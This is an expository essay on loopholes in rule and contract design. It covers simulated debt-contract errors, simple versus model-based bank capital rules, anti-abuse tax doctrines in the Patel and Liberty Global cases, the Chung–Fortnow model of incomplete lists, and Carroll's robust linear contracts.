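One important term applies when the agent stands on an investment with nothing around it. That investment is probably bad, left over after he took its good neighbour, so the contract should move him on. When Ayotte and Badawi changed this term to autonomy, the average score fell from 9.3 to −9.2 in generation 50 and from 21.9 to −22.6 in generation 300. The same mistake did more damage in generation 300 because an agent who is free to travel further has more chances to exploit it. Better terms for blocking bad investments make it worthwhile to give the agent more freedom, but that freedom makes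 a failure in those terms more harmful.

Greater freedom of movement explains only part of this. When Ayotte and Badawi made agents in generation 300 wander at random across empty squares instead of heading for the nearest investment, the loss from the mistake was still 38.1 points, down from 44.5. This 6.4-point drop is about a quarter of the gap between the early and late contracts.

The results also don't show that lenders should return to cruder contracts. If this were the only possible mistake, a principal who cared about the average score should choose the late contract as long as the chance of the mistake was below about 48 percent. Real lawyers would also guard the most dangerous terms especially carefully, whereas the simulated mistakes are random. On the other hand, unlike the simulated agent, real borrowers search for mistakes. Because all the contracts have 128 terms, the simulation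 is better evidence about the danger of permitting more activity than about that of writing longer contracts.

### The case for a few simple rules

Richard Epstein argues in *The Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (2006) that traditional rules of thumb often settle private disputes better than administrative expertise does. Officials have the same limited understanding and self-interest as ordinary people, he says, and complex law gives them more power. Epstein prefers rules that set absolute priorities, judge conduct by its outcome, or divide things in simple proportions. For example, if a bankrupt firm can repay 40 percent of what it owes to creditors of equal rank, each gets 40 cents on the dollar. Judging by outcomes also removes some loopholes, because a firm that must pay for any harm it causes gains nothing by finding a gap in a list of precautions.

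Andrew Haldane, then an official at the Bank of England, made a similar argument about banks in a 2012 speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*. A dog can catch a frisbee without calculating its flight path, and Haldane thought regulators facing great uncertainty should also rely on simple measures instead of thousands of estimates.

A simple ban may even achieve some of what a detailed one would if enforcement is imperfect. The Harvard Law Review note *Rule Porousness and the Design of Legal Directives* (2008) gives the example of delivery drivers who park illegally and treat the fines as a cost of doing business. If a driver expects to pay an average of $30 per illegal stop, he will make the stop when it is worth $50 to him but not when it is worth $10. The city doesn't have to write an exemption for urgent deliveries, so nobody can pretend to qualify for one. The note acknowledges that this method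 works less well when the people most willing to pay are simply the richest, or when they do the most harm.

Simple rules can also leave very wide gaps, as "wear helmets" and paying typists by the keystroke did, though both were about as simple as a rule can be. A crude rule may also burden harmless people because it can't distinguish them from those who do harm. Neither side can settle the question in general, but bank regulation provides an unusually direct test.

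### Simple ratios and risk models in banking

Banks must finance part of their assets with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks often prefer less capital than is best for society, partly because they expect a government to rescue them in a crisis. The simplest rule is a leverage ratio, which requires the same capital for every dollar of assets, however risky. A more complex rule requires more capital for riskier assets, and the most complex versions let banks estimate the risk with their own models.

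The table uses invented figures to compare these rules for a bank with $100 of loans. The third row assumes the bank understates its risks enough to cut the requirement by 15 percent.

| Rule | Capital for safe loans | Capital for risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio of 5 percent | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Bank's own model, honest estimates | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Bank's own model, understated risk | $1.70 | $8.50 |
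| Leverage ratio or understated model, whichever is higher | $5.00 | $8.50 |

The leverage ratio has an obvious loophole, since the bank can swap all its safe loans for risky ones and earn more interest without adding any capital. Under the models, the bank would need several dollars more capital after the swap, even if it understated the risk. But understating the risk would leave it with too little capital at every level of risk.

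Some evidence suggests that leverage ratios do discourage banks from holding safe assets. American regulators recently relaxed one such ratio for the largest banks. *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said banks were using the extra room to buy more US government debt. Bowman is not a neutral judge of her own agency's reform, and banks may have had other reasons to buy.

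The evidence about banks' own models is much stronger. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies loans in Germany after the country adopted the international Basel II rules in 2007. Large banks could use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default to calculate their capital requirements once supervisors had approved the model for that group of loans. Approval took time, so a bank might have some loans under the new system and others still under the old one, where its estimates did not affect its capital requirements.

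This made it possible to compare different banks' estimates for the same firm. A firm might have borrowed from two large banks, one with approval for that type of loan and the other still waiting for it. Both estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year, but only the approved bank could reduce its capital requirement with a low estimate. For the same firm in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. At a typical level of risk, this difference cut the capital requirement by about 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

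Losses on loans under the new system were similar to or higher than those under the old one, and so were the interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. They underestimated defaults most where it saved them the most capital, for example when they were short of it. Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76 percent more, if the requirement had reflected actual default rates. The banks using the new system also increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to those that stayed with the old one, so a larger share of lending came from large banks that held too little capital and whose failure would do the most damage.

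The worst errors involved loans made after the reform, while estimates for existing borrowers barely changed when their loans moved to the new system. Banks therefore do not seem to have cheated by simply revising old estimates downwards. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They acknowledge other possible explanations, and they did not weigh the missing capital against the benefits of extra lending.

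In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. Their evidence supports transparency more clearly than simplicity. The study compares banks' own models with an older system of broad risk categories, so it doesn't show how a leverage ratio would have performed. The large banks all made the same detailed estimates, but these were less accurate where low estimates let banks hold less capital. The problem was much worse under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

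American regulators plan to keep the rules detailed but stop banks from making most of the estimates themselves. The largest US banks have had to calculate their capital requirements in two ways, one of which uses their own models, and meet the stricter result. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from one of the main US bank regulators, summarises a March 2026 proposal to replace both calculations with a single standardised one. The requirement for a mortgage, for example, would depend on the size of the loan relative to the value of the property. Hogan Lovells' *Federal banking agencies issue long awaited Basel III endgame reproposal* describes the new system as more differentiated than the current standardised rules but less tailored than internal models.

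Banks would still use models for some trading risks. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that the proposal leaves out the international standard's "output floor" for these risks. The floor stops a modelled requirement from falling too far below the standardised one. The rules were not yet final in early December 2026. On December 1, Bowman told Congress she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on them by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*.

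The last row of the table shows why a designer might combine a simple rule with a detailed one. The leverage ratio limits what a bank can gain by understating the risk of safe loans, and the model makes it hold more capital if it switches to risky ones. Pakistan used the same approach when it taxed companies on profits or turnover, whichever produced the higher bill. The drawback is that a bank that really does hold safe assets needs $5 of capital instead of $2.

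If a bank could instead choose the *lower* requirement, it would use the model for safe loans, needing only $1.70, and the leverage ratio for risky ones, needing only $5. Small American banks can choose to meet a special leverage ratio instead of the risk-based requirements, and the Federal Reserve and other regulators finalised changes to this option in April 2026. The choice spares small banks from having to learn complex rules, but the ratio has to be high enough that banks don't choose it just because their loans are risky.

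### When more detail helps

Detailed rules reduce the gain from exploiting loopholes when the details depend on facts that are hard to fake and that someone other than the agent can check. For example, a bank can fairly easily skew its own estimate of a borrower's chance of default. Misstating the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house is harder, though a friendly valuer could help.

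The effect of added detail also depends on whether it limits what an agent may do or permits something new. A permission without a limit can give a small drafting mistake very large consequences. The limits in J. Crew's loan agreement did not close the trap door, but they kept the company from moving more than $250 million through it. Ayotte and Badawi report that Covenant Review, a firm that analyses debt contracts, considered the same trap door more dangerous in high-yield bonds, which typically lack such limits.

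Adding a provision is also riskier in a larger rulebook, because it can interact with more existing provisions. Suppose a loophole costs a government $1 million a year and a new provision would close it, but each pairing of that provision with an existing one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating another loophole just as expensive. In a code of 100 provisions, the expected cost of new loopholes is $100,000 a year, so the government should add the provision. In a code of 2,000, the expected cost is $2 million a year, so the government should leave the original loophole open. If the drafters can confine the new provision to a chapter with 50 others, so that it cannot affect the rest of the code, the expected cost falls to $50,000 a year and the provision is worth adding.

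## Purpose clauses and discretion as a backstop

A government that cannot safely add another provision to its tax code can instead write one clause that lets courts disregard any arrangement that follows the code's wording but defeats its purpose. Such an anti-abuse clause is a standard, like "drive at a reasonable speed", because a court or an official decides part of what it requires after people have acted. The content of a rule, such as "drive no faster than 55 miles per hour", is fixed beforehand.

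In his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow compared the work that each requires. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to study the conduct in advance. A standard postpones that study, but people then have to guess how it applies to them, and a court has to work out the answer in each dispute. Rules are therefore better suited than standards to conduct that happens often, but not to conduct that happens rarely.

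Suppose a rule about dumping a chemical costs $200,000 to write and $50 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $20,000 to write and $500 each time. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 400 cases. If factories dump a common solvent 10,000 times, the rule costs $700,000 and the standard about $5 million. If they dump an obscure compound 20 times, the rule costs $201,000 and the standard $30,000. Precedent narrows the gap in the cost of applying them, since a court's first ruling under a standard can guide everyone who comes later.

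### Simple rules with a clause behind them

Kaplow's advice to use rules for common transactions and standards for rare ones is harder to apply in tax, because taxpayers can make a rare transaction common once the wording of the code favours it, as they did with the mixing bowl partnership. In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), Weisbach proposed writing simple rules for ordinary transactions and backing them with an anti-abuse clause, which is a standard. If the clause deters most people from copying an exploit, the exploit stays rare, and handling it with a standard still costs less than writing a detailed rule.

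If a tax code has 30 gaps and each takes a $200,000 provision to close, closing them all costs $6 million and gives every taxpayer 30 more provisions to read. A single purpose clause covering all the gaps costs $20,000 to write, plus, say, $50,000 for each dispute that reaches court. The clause is cheaper if it leads to fewer than about 120 disputes. If it is so weak that a thousand taxpayers are willing to test it in court, the provisions would have been cheaper.

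Usually only the government can invoke an anti-abuse clause. When a company buys back its own shares, the tax authority may argue that the payment was really a dividend, but a company that pays a dividend normally can't argue later that it was really a buyback. Levmore (1999), in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, defended this asymmetry by comparing the government to an airline. A passenger who reaches the gate too late can lose her seat, but the airline owes her nothing if the plane is late. Levmore thought most passengers accept this because they would not pay the higher fares equal treatment would require. He thought most taxpayers would likewise prefer lower tax rates to a right to recharacterise their own transactions.

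Suppose a business owes $30,000 in tax in a good year and $10,000 in a bad one under one legal form, and $20,000 in either under another. If good and bad years are equally likely, both forms cost $20,000 on average. An owner with the right to choose the form after the year ended would pay $20,000 in good years and $10,000 in bad ones, or $15,000 on average. If every owner did this, the government would have to raise rates by a third to collect the same revenue.

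The comparison with airlines is weaker on another point, because a passenger who dislikes an airline's terms can take a train. A more persuasive argument is that the taxpayer, not the government, chose the legal form, and did so knowing the law.

### Judging people by their reasons

Most anti-abuse clauses also consider why the taxpayer acted, so two people can sign identical papers and owe different amounts. A case from the 1970s shows why a designer might accept this. David and Angela Boyter, a married couple in Maryland, would each have paid less tax as a single person, and the tax rules went by their marital status on December 31. Late in 1975 they flew to the Caribbean and divorced, then remarried in January. They did much the same the next year. A rule that ignored all year-end divorces would have burdened people whose marriages really had ended, whereas a test of motive affects only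 couples like the Boyters.

Motive is hard to observe, though, and an agent who knows that a court will look for a business reason can write one down. Many clauses therefore test both the motive for a transaction and its effects.

### Three versions

*Patel v. Commissioner* (Jones, 2025), a US Tax Court ruling, traces the American doctrine of economic substance to *Gregory v. Helvering*, a 1935 Supreme Court case. Evelyn Gregory had tried to avoid tax by moving shares into a new corporation that promptly passed them on to her. The Court agreed that she had followed the terms of the statute and that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but it ruled against her because the reorganisation was a pretence.

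Over the next 75 years, appeals courts came to apply the doctrine differently. Some upheld a transaction only if it had both a real economic effect and a business purpose, some required just one of these, and others weighed a range of factors. In 2010 Congress put the doctrine into the tax code and required both the effect and the purpose.

The British clause, from 2013, applies only if a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement and if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call the second condition the double reasonableness test. A judge who considers a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if a sensible person could consider it reasonable. The tax authority has to prove its case, and it must normally ask an independent advisory panel for an opinion before using the clause. The court has to take that opinion into account.

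Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988. Its courts ask whether there was a tax benefit, whether the transaction was an avoidance transaction, and whether it abused the provisions the taxpayer relied on. In *Deans Knight* (2023), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a company with about $90 million in unused losses and other deductions. Canadian law restricts the use of such losses after someone acquires control of a company, so an investor arranged to get most of the benefits of control without a majority of the votes. The court ruled against the company by seven to one. Parliament strengthened the rule the following year.

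| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of motive | The taxpayer needs a substantial purpose other than federal income tax | A tax advantage was a main purpose | A tax benefit was a main purpose |
| Main test of conduct | Whether his economic position changed meaningfully, apart from tax | Whether anyone could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable | Whether it misuses or abuses the provisions; a lack of economic substance tends to indicate that it does |
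| Penalty on top of the tax | 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if undisclosed | 60 percent of the tax advantage | 25 percent of the tax benefit, unless disclosed |

Before the amendment, a Canadian taxpayer could escape the rule by showing that his *primary* purpose was something other than tax. Someone whose motives were 60 percent business and 40 percent tax could therefore escape it. Under the new wording he probably can't, and the dispute is then about whether he abused the provisions.

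### A surgeon's insurance companies

Sunil Patel, the taxpayer in the case before Jones, is an eye surgeon in Texas with several medical businesses. He set up two small insurance companies, and his businesses bought policies from them and deducted the premiums from their taxable income. An insurer that took in no more than $1.2 million a year in premiums (later $2.2 million) could choose to pay tax only on its investment income. If the arrangement worked, nobody paid income tax on the premiums. At the top federal rate of the time, 39.6 percent, a $1.2 million premium would save about $475,000 in tax.

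Before applying the two-part test, a court has to find that the doctrine is "relevant" to the transaction. Courts must decide this as if Congress had never passed the statute, so Jones looked at earlier cases. Courts had often applied the doctrine to insurance. In a very similar case from 1995, a company had deducted premiums that passed through an outside insurer to the company's own subsidiary in Bermuda, which had only $120,000 of capital. Jones concluded that the doctrine was relevant to Patel's companies too.

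Jones then asked whether the transactions had meaningfully changed the Patels' economic position apart from the tax, and found that they had not. Patel's insurers paid 51 percent of their premiums into a pool that was supposed to spread risk among many such companies, but much of the money came back within a year. His businesses paid these insurers just over $4.5 million over the four years in dispute. They also kept their ordinary commercial insurance, which covered many of the same risks for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year.

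That was enough to decide the case, since a transaction has to pass both parts, but she also looked for a substantial purpose other than tax. Patel told the actuary what premiums he wanted to pay, and his assistant once asked "what the max is that we can pay into the captive". A lawyer wrote a business plan for the first insurer only after Patel had decided to create it. Patel said a malpractice incident was one reason he wanted his own insurer, but he never bought malpractice cover from it.

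The Patels argued that Congress had deliberately used a tax break to encourage small insurers. Jones replied that the tax break applied to insurance companies' income, whereas the dispute was about deducting premiums for something that wasn't insurance. A taxpayer who does what an incentive is meant to reward has a better argument. In *Cross Refined Coal v. Commissioner* (2022), which the Patels cited, an appeals court let investors keep tax credits for producing cleaner-burning coal, even though the business could not have made a profit without them.

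The Tax Court had already disallowed the Patels' deductions in 2024 on separate grounds, because the arrangement didn't count as insurance. The economic substance ruling added a 20 percent penalty, which rose to 40 percent for two of the years because the Patels had not adequately disclosed the arrangement on their returns. Jones, quoting an earlier ruling, wrote that a disclosure has to be more than "a clue that would intrigue the likes of Sherlock Holmes".

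Even the higher penalty may deter few calculating agents. A taxpayer who loses repays $100 for every $100 saved and pays another $40. Ignoring fees and interest, Becker's condition then requires at least a 71 percent chance that the authority will catch him and win. With a 20 percent penalty, the required chance rises to 83 percent. The discount for disclosure is also weak, because disclosing a scheme invites an audit. The discount cuts the loss from $140 to $120, so disclosure pays only if it raises his chance of losing by less than a sixth.

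### When the American doctrine applies

Most of the recent argument in American courts has been about the word "relevant". Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, devised a four-step plan called Project Soy after the 2017 tax reform. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* explains that the plan exploited a gap between the dates on which two parts of the reform took effect. One part let companies deduct certain dividends from foreign subsidiaries, and the other taxed much of their foreign income. Liberty Global reorganised its subsidiaries, sold one before the tax year ended, and claimed a $2.4 billion deduction. The Treasury tried to close the gap with a retroactive regulation, but a federal judge struck it down in 2022 because the Treasury had not first let the public comment. The government then relied on the economic substance doctrine.

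According to Crowell & Moring's *Threshold Relevancy Determination Rejected*, Liberty Global had conceded that the first three steps failed the two-part test. The case therefore depended on whether the doctrine was relevant, as did a tax refund that Bloomberg Government's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026) valued at $110 million.

The trial judge held in 2023 that relevance was not a separate question, so the doctrine automatically applied to any transaction that failed the two-part test. In *Patel*, seventeen other Tax Court judges joined Jones in rejecting this reading because it would make the word "relevant" redundant. Five months later, in April 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit upheld the result against Liberty Global. Murphy (2026) wrote the majority opinion. As quoted in Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers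 with an Opinion*, the court held that the doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the code "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress".

Tax lawyers disagree about what this means. Crowell & Moring concluded that the court had rejected a separate test of relevance. Alston & Bird (2026) thought the court had not explicitly done so but had made the requirement much weaker in practice. In August the full Tenth Circuit issued an order refusing to rehear the case, *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*. Judge Allison Eid dissented, and two colleagues joined her. She would have decided relevance as Jones did, by looking at how courts had applied the doctrine before 2010.

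The Tax Court has continued to apply the economic substance doctrine to small insurers. Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reported in May that Curtis Kadau, who owned a metal-coating business, must pay a 40 percent penalty. Federal Tax Procedure's *More on the Economic Substance Doctrine (ESD) and Relevancy in § 7701(o)* (2026), a blog post, found the result unsurprising on the facts. The Tax Court follows the precedent of the court that would hear the taxpayer's appeal, so a company in Colorado, in the Tenth Circuit, may now face a broader doctrine than one in Texas.

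The difference matters most for new exploits. If relevance depends on similarity to past cases, the inventor of an unfamiliar scheme can argue that no court has applied the doctrine to anything like it. Yet a backstop is most useful against schemes nobody foresaw. Jones limited this problem by adding that courts are as free to recognise new contexts as they were before 2010. Under the Tenth Circuit's approach, a scheme's novelty does not protect it, but judges have to decide what Congress intended.

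### Less avoidance and more wasted effort

In *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines* (2002), Weisbach examined how these doctrines affect the efficiency of the whole tax system. When taxpayers can avoid tax easily, a higher rate mostly produces more avoidance. Although a wider doctrine is not always better, a stronger one makes taxable income less responsive to the rate, so the government can raise the same revenue with less waste.

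The size of this effect depends on e, the elasticity of reported income. If the tax rate is t, a small increase that would have raised $1 if nobody responded actually raises

1 − e × t/(1 − t).

With a tax rate of 40 percent and an elasticity of taxable income of 0.6, an increase that would raise $1 if taxpayers did not respond raises only 60 cents. Taxpayers are about $1 worse off, because those who avoid the increase spend nearly as much on avoidance as they save in tax. Each dollar of revenue costs them $1.67. If a stronger anti-avoidance doctrine cuts the elasticity to 0.3, the increase raises 80 cents, and each dollar of revenue costs taxpayers $1.25.

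But a taxpayer can respond to a test of economic substance by adding substance to a tax scheme. He might hold a risky investment for a year, or open an office he doesn't need, to make the scheme look like a business. A scheme that existed only on paper would have cost him only legal fees, but this one also uses labor and capital.

Suppose 100 taxpayers could each save $100,000 with a scheme that costs $10,000 in fees. To pass the test, each must also carry out some real activity that is useless to him. The cost of this activity starts at zero and rises in equal steps from one taxpayer to the next. A taxpayer uses the scheme if the activity costs him less than $90,000.

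| Cost of the activity needed to pass | Taxpayers who use the scheme | Total they spend | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Up to $90,000 | 100 | $5.5 million | $10 million |
| Up to $200,000 | 45 | $2.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Up to $450,000 | 20 | $1.1 million | $2 million |

The weakest test is worse than none, because everyone passes it and spends an extra $4.5 million in total. The middle test recovers $5.5 million in tax but adds about $1.5 million of waste. If the government could raise the same amount elsewhere at a cost of 25 cents per dollar, or about $1.4 million, this test would not quite be worth having. The strictest test recovers $8 million and adds only $100,000 of waste. A test of substance should therefore be hard to pass, and should require something that is cheap for a real business but expensive for a pretend one, such as bearing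 a genuine risk of loss rather than filling in board minutes.

The table leaves out what a strict test does to honest businesses. If the test caught enough of them by mistake, the middle option could be better.

### Why a long list can weaken a general clause

The tax code contains thousands of specific provisions, and a judge might take that detail as a sign that Congress had thought of everything it wanted to forbid. James Iredell, later a US Supreme Court justice, made a similar argument at North Carolina's ratifying convention in 1788. He said a bill of rights would be dangerous because listing some rights would imply that the government could infringe all the others. Economists tell a story about a man named Sanford, who wrote a very detailed contract for his new house but forgot to mention the roof. When the roof leaked, he lost in court because the judge reasoned that someone so thorough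 must have thought about the roof and decided that a leak was acceptable.

Chung and Fortnow (2014) prove in *Loopholes* that, under certain conditions, the obvious remedy of adding a sentence saying that the list is incomplete changes nothing.

Their model has a legislator and a judge. There are very many harmless actions and either one or two harmful ones, with equal probability. When he writes the law, a short-sighted legislator has thought of one action, and a far-sighted legislator has thought of two. The simplest law forbids whatever is unfair. The legislator can also name particular actions as legal or illegal, at a very small cost.

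Later a case arises that is equally likely to involve a harmless or a harmful action. If the law names the action, the judge follows the law. Otherwise she can allow it, forbid it, or investigate whether it is fair. Investigation takes effort, which she dislikes, and sometimes gives the wrong answer. The legislator cares about wrong answers but not about her effort.

Suppose investigations are wrong 12 percent of the time, and the judge dislikes the effort as much as a further 7 percent chance of error. She will then investigate only if a guess would be wrong more than 19 percent of the time. If the law names nothing, a guess would be wrong half the time, so she investigates. If it names one harmful action, most of the remaining cases are harmless, and guessing that a case is harmless would be wrong 20 percent of the time if that action was the only one the legislator thought of. If he also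 thought of a harmless one, the figure falls to 18 percent, because a longer search that turned up only one harmful action makes a second less likely. The judge would therefore investigate in the first case but not in the second. (The published figures are slightly lower, about 17 and 15 percent, because the published calculation does not allow for unlisted cases being more common when there is a second harmful action, but the argument is the same.)

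| What the legislator thought of | Errors if he names nothing | Errors if he names the harmful action and the judge allows the rest | Errors if he names it and she investigates the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful action | 12% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| One harmful and one harmless action | 12% | 10.9% | 7.3% |

If the judge allows every action that isn't on a list, the far-sighted legislator (second row) still does better by writing a list, while the short-sighted legislator (first row) does better by naming nothing, even though he knows of a harmful action and could forbid it with little effort. The judge therefore concludes that anyone who wrote a list was far-sighted, and she is right to allow the actions not on it.

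The short-sighted legislator would like to name the action and add, "I have probably missed something." If the judge believed him, his errors would fall to 7.5 percent. But the same sentence would also reduce the far-sighted legislator's errors, from 10.9 to 7.3 percent. Both can add it equally easily, so the judge can't use it to tell which of them wrote the law. The Bill of Rights includes a similar sentence, the Ninth Amendment, and American courts have rarely relied on it to protect an unlisted right. That fits the theory, although judges may also avoid the amendment because it gives them little guidance about which rights to protect.

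The result depends on the numbers assumed. If investigating took less effort, the judge would still investigate unlisted cases after the law had named one harmful action, and the legislator could safely write down everything he knew. If investigations were wrong more than one time in eight, the legislator would prefer a list even though the judge would allow everything not on it. The argument also fails if he cares about her effort as much as she does.

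The model also assumes, less realistically, that a list doesn't help the judge to investigate. Real judges use the examples in a statute to work out its purpose, so a list can make their judgement of unlisted cases more accurate. Nor do judges always treat detail as a sign of completeness. In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), a statute banned employers from bringing in foreign workers under contract. It exempted actors, artists, lecturers, singers and servants, but not pastors. The Supreme Court still let a New York church hire an English pastor. Chung and Fortnow suggest that the justices thought Congress had forgotten about pastors, though they admit that the justices may just have favoured churches.

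### Whether a duty to consider purpose works better

A judge has to do more under a statutory duty to consider purpose than under a sentence admitting that a list is incomplete. In the model, however, nobody can observe whether she has really investigated, so the legislator can't order her to do it, and the theorem still applies if only the statute's wording changes. She could recite the duty, discuss the statute's purpose, and rule as she would have anyway.

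A duty can avoid this result by changing how courts work. American judges have to publish reasons that an appeal court can check, and Jones needed many pages of facts to apply the two parts of the test, so effort is much easier to observe there than in the model. The British advisory panel makes the judge's work easier because experts consider the arrangement before it reaches her. In the example, if their opinion cut her effort from 7 to 4, the total burden of investigating would be 16. She would investigate, because that is less than the 18 or 20 percent risk of allowing an unlisted action after the law has named one harmful action.

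The American relevance requirement could have the opposite effect, because a judge who finds the doctrine irrelevant never has to apply the two-part test. Still, American courts have disregarded tax schemes for 90 years while the code kept getting longer, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Iredell's argument.

### Certainty, discretion and the words of the statute

People who plan their affairs want to know in advance what they will owe. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which filed a brief in the Liberty Global case, argues in *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* that the doctrine should be narrow because many innocent decisions are partly about tax. This worry is more serious because taxpayers can't escape the American penalty by showing that they relied in good faith on professional advice.

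The cost of uncertainty depends on how well courts tell honest taxpayers from others. Suppose a reorganisation with a genuine business purpose also saves $100,000 in tax. If there is a 5 percent chance that a court will wrongly disallow the saving and add a 40 percent penalty, the clause costs the company $7,000 on average. For a pure tax scheme with the same saving and penalty but a 75 percent chance of failing, the average cost is $105,000, which is more than the scheme saves. The designer can reduce the honest company's risk further with a safe harbour, a precise rule that guarantees favourable treatment to anyone who meets it. Levmore's example is a merger in which the old shareholders receive more than half of their payment in new shares. Companies that stay inside this limit can be confident of tax-free treatment, and others may still get it if they can persuade the authority. But companies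 can also exploit the wording of a safe harbour, unless the purpose clause applies there too.

Officials could use a broad clause to extract settlements from taxpayers who have done nothing wrong. Eid objected that the Tenth Circuit's test leaves too much to courts and the government. The usual reply is that other people check the officials. In the Patel case, the tax authority accepted that it had to prove the lack of economic substance, and it lost its economic substance penalty for 2013 because the agent had not obtained the supervisor's approval that the law required. But some safeguards are easy to remove. From 2011, American tax examiners needed a senior executive's approval to use the economic substance doctrine, but the tax authority dropped that requirement in 2022 without any change in the law. A safeguard written into statute, like Britain's panel, is harder to remove.

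Textualists object to the whole approach because they think judges should apply the words a legislature enacted rather than its supposed intentions. In *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner* (2017), the Benenson family had combined two tax breaks, one for exporters and one for retirement accounts, to move more than $5 million into accounts with annual contribution limits of a few thousand dollars. A federal appeals court allowed it, holding that the family had followed the tax code and that it was up to Congress to close the gap.

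This objection was stronger when judges had invented the doctrine. Since 2010, courts that disregard transactions without economic substance have been following a statute. But the statute also contains the word "relevant", and Jones and Eid both used textualist arguments to give that word more weight. Courts that apply the clause still need some idea of what the other provisions are for. Katz and Sandroni doubt anti-evasion rules because a law serving several principles may have no clear purpose to defeat. That doubt has little force in the case of the surgeon whose premiums moved in a circle. It has more force in the Liberty Global case, where the supposed purpose has to be inferred from two starting dates in a 185-page statute, and few members of Congress are likely to have noticed that the dates differed.

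## Paying for results when the agent has options the designer did not foresee

Anti-abuse clauses work because a court can examine what the agent did. An employer who sees only results can't do that, so the pay scheme itself has to protect her. For her, a loophole is an action she didn't consider when she designed the scheme. When Lincoln Electric paid its typists by the keystroke, it knew they could type faster, but it apparently didn't foresee that a typist might keep tapping one key over lunch.

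Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asked which pay scheme best protects a designer who knows some of the actions an agent can take, when he may have any number of others. In his model, each action has a non-negative cost to the agent and produces different levels of output with different probabilities. The designer sees the output but not the action. The agent's pay can never fall below zero, and both are risk-neutral. She judges each scheme by its guarantee, the lowest expected profit she could get, whatever extra actions the agent has.

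Carroll proved that, among schemes that don't involve a lottery, none has a higher guarantee than the best linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output.

### How a fixed share protects the designer

Suppose a shop owner hires a manager. She knows that he can work hard, which brings in $100 a day and costs him $25 worth of effort. If she pays him half of what the shop brings in, hard work leaves him with $50 − $25 = $25. He may have other options, but he will choose one only if it also leaves him with at least $25, so his pay must be at least $25. The owner keeps the other half, so she also makes at least $25, whatever he does.

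The general argument has the same steps. Let s be the agent's share, e the average output of the known action and c its cost. The known action gives him se − c, and having more options can't make him worse off. His pay is at least as large as what he has left after his costs. For each dollar of his pay, the designer keeps (1 − s)/s dollars. Her average profit is therefore at least

(1 − s)/s × (se − c).

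A larger share gives the manager more to lose by abandoning hard work, but it leaves less for the owner.

| Manager's share | Owner's profit if he works hard | Owner's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | $70 | $11.67 |
| 40 percent | $60 | $22.50 |
| 50 percent | $50 | $25.00 |
| 60 percent | $40 | $23.33 |
| 80 percent | $20 | $13.75 |

The guarantee is highest when s = √(c/e), and it then equals (√e − √c)². In the example, the best share is √(25/100), or one half, and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = $25.

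A more careful argument could not raise this figure, because the manager might find a way to bring in $51 a day with no effort. He would then earn $25.50 and prefer that to hard work, and the owner's profit would drop from $50 to $25.50.

### Why a bonus protects her less

Suppose the owner instead pays a $40 bonus for every day on which the shop takes at least $50. If hard work is the manager's only option, he is $15 better off working, and she keeps $60, $10 more than under the half share. But then he discovers an effortless alternative that brings in $50 on two days out of five and nothing on the others.

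| Scheme | Manager's gain from hard work | Manager's average gain from the alternative | Owner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half share | $25 | $10 | $50 |
| $40 bonus | $15 | $16 | $4 |

The bonus is a notch, so it pays the same for a $50 day as for a $100 day. Under the half share, the manager would lose $15 a day by switching, so he keeps working.

To prove the full theorem, Carroll shows how to improve any such scheme by replacing it with a straight line. The bonus lets the manager earn $15 after costs, so the owner knows his average pay will be at least $15. If it is $15, the worst case for her is a mix of days with $50 in sales and days with none. She then pays him 80 cents per dollar of output and keeps an average of $3.75.

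If she instead pays the manager 80 percent of output every day, he earns the same as under the bonus when output is $50 and more when it is $100, so he can't be worse off. Hard work gives him $55, and she keeps 20 cents for every 80 cents she pays him, so her guarantee rises to $13.75. For some schemes, the linear payment rule also includes a fixed payment, which the designer can drop because it doesn't affect what the agent chooses. She can then switch to the best share, which here is 50 percent and guarantees her $25.

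### What the protection costs

A designer who knew all the agent's options would often do better with another scheme. If the manager could only work hard or do nothing, the owner could pay him just over $25 for each $100 day and keep almost $75. With the half share, she gives up a third of that to protect herself against options he may not have.

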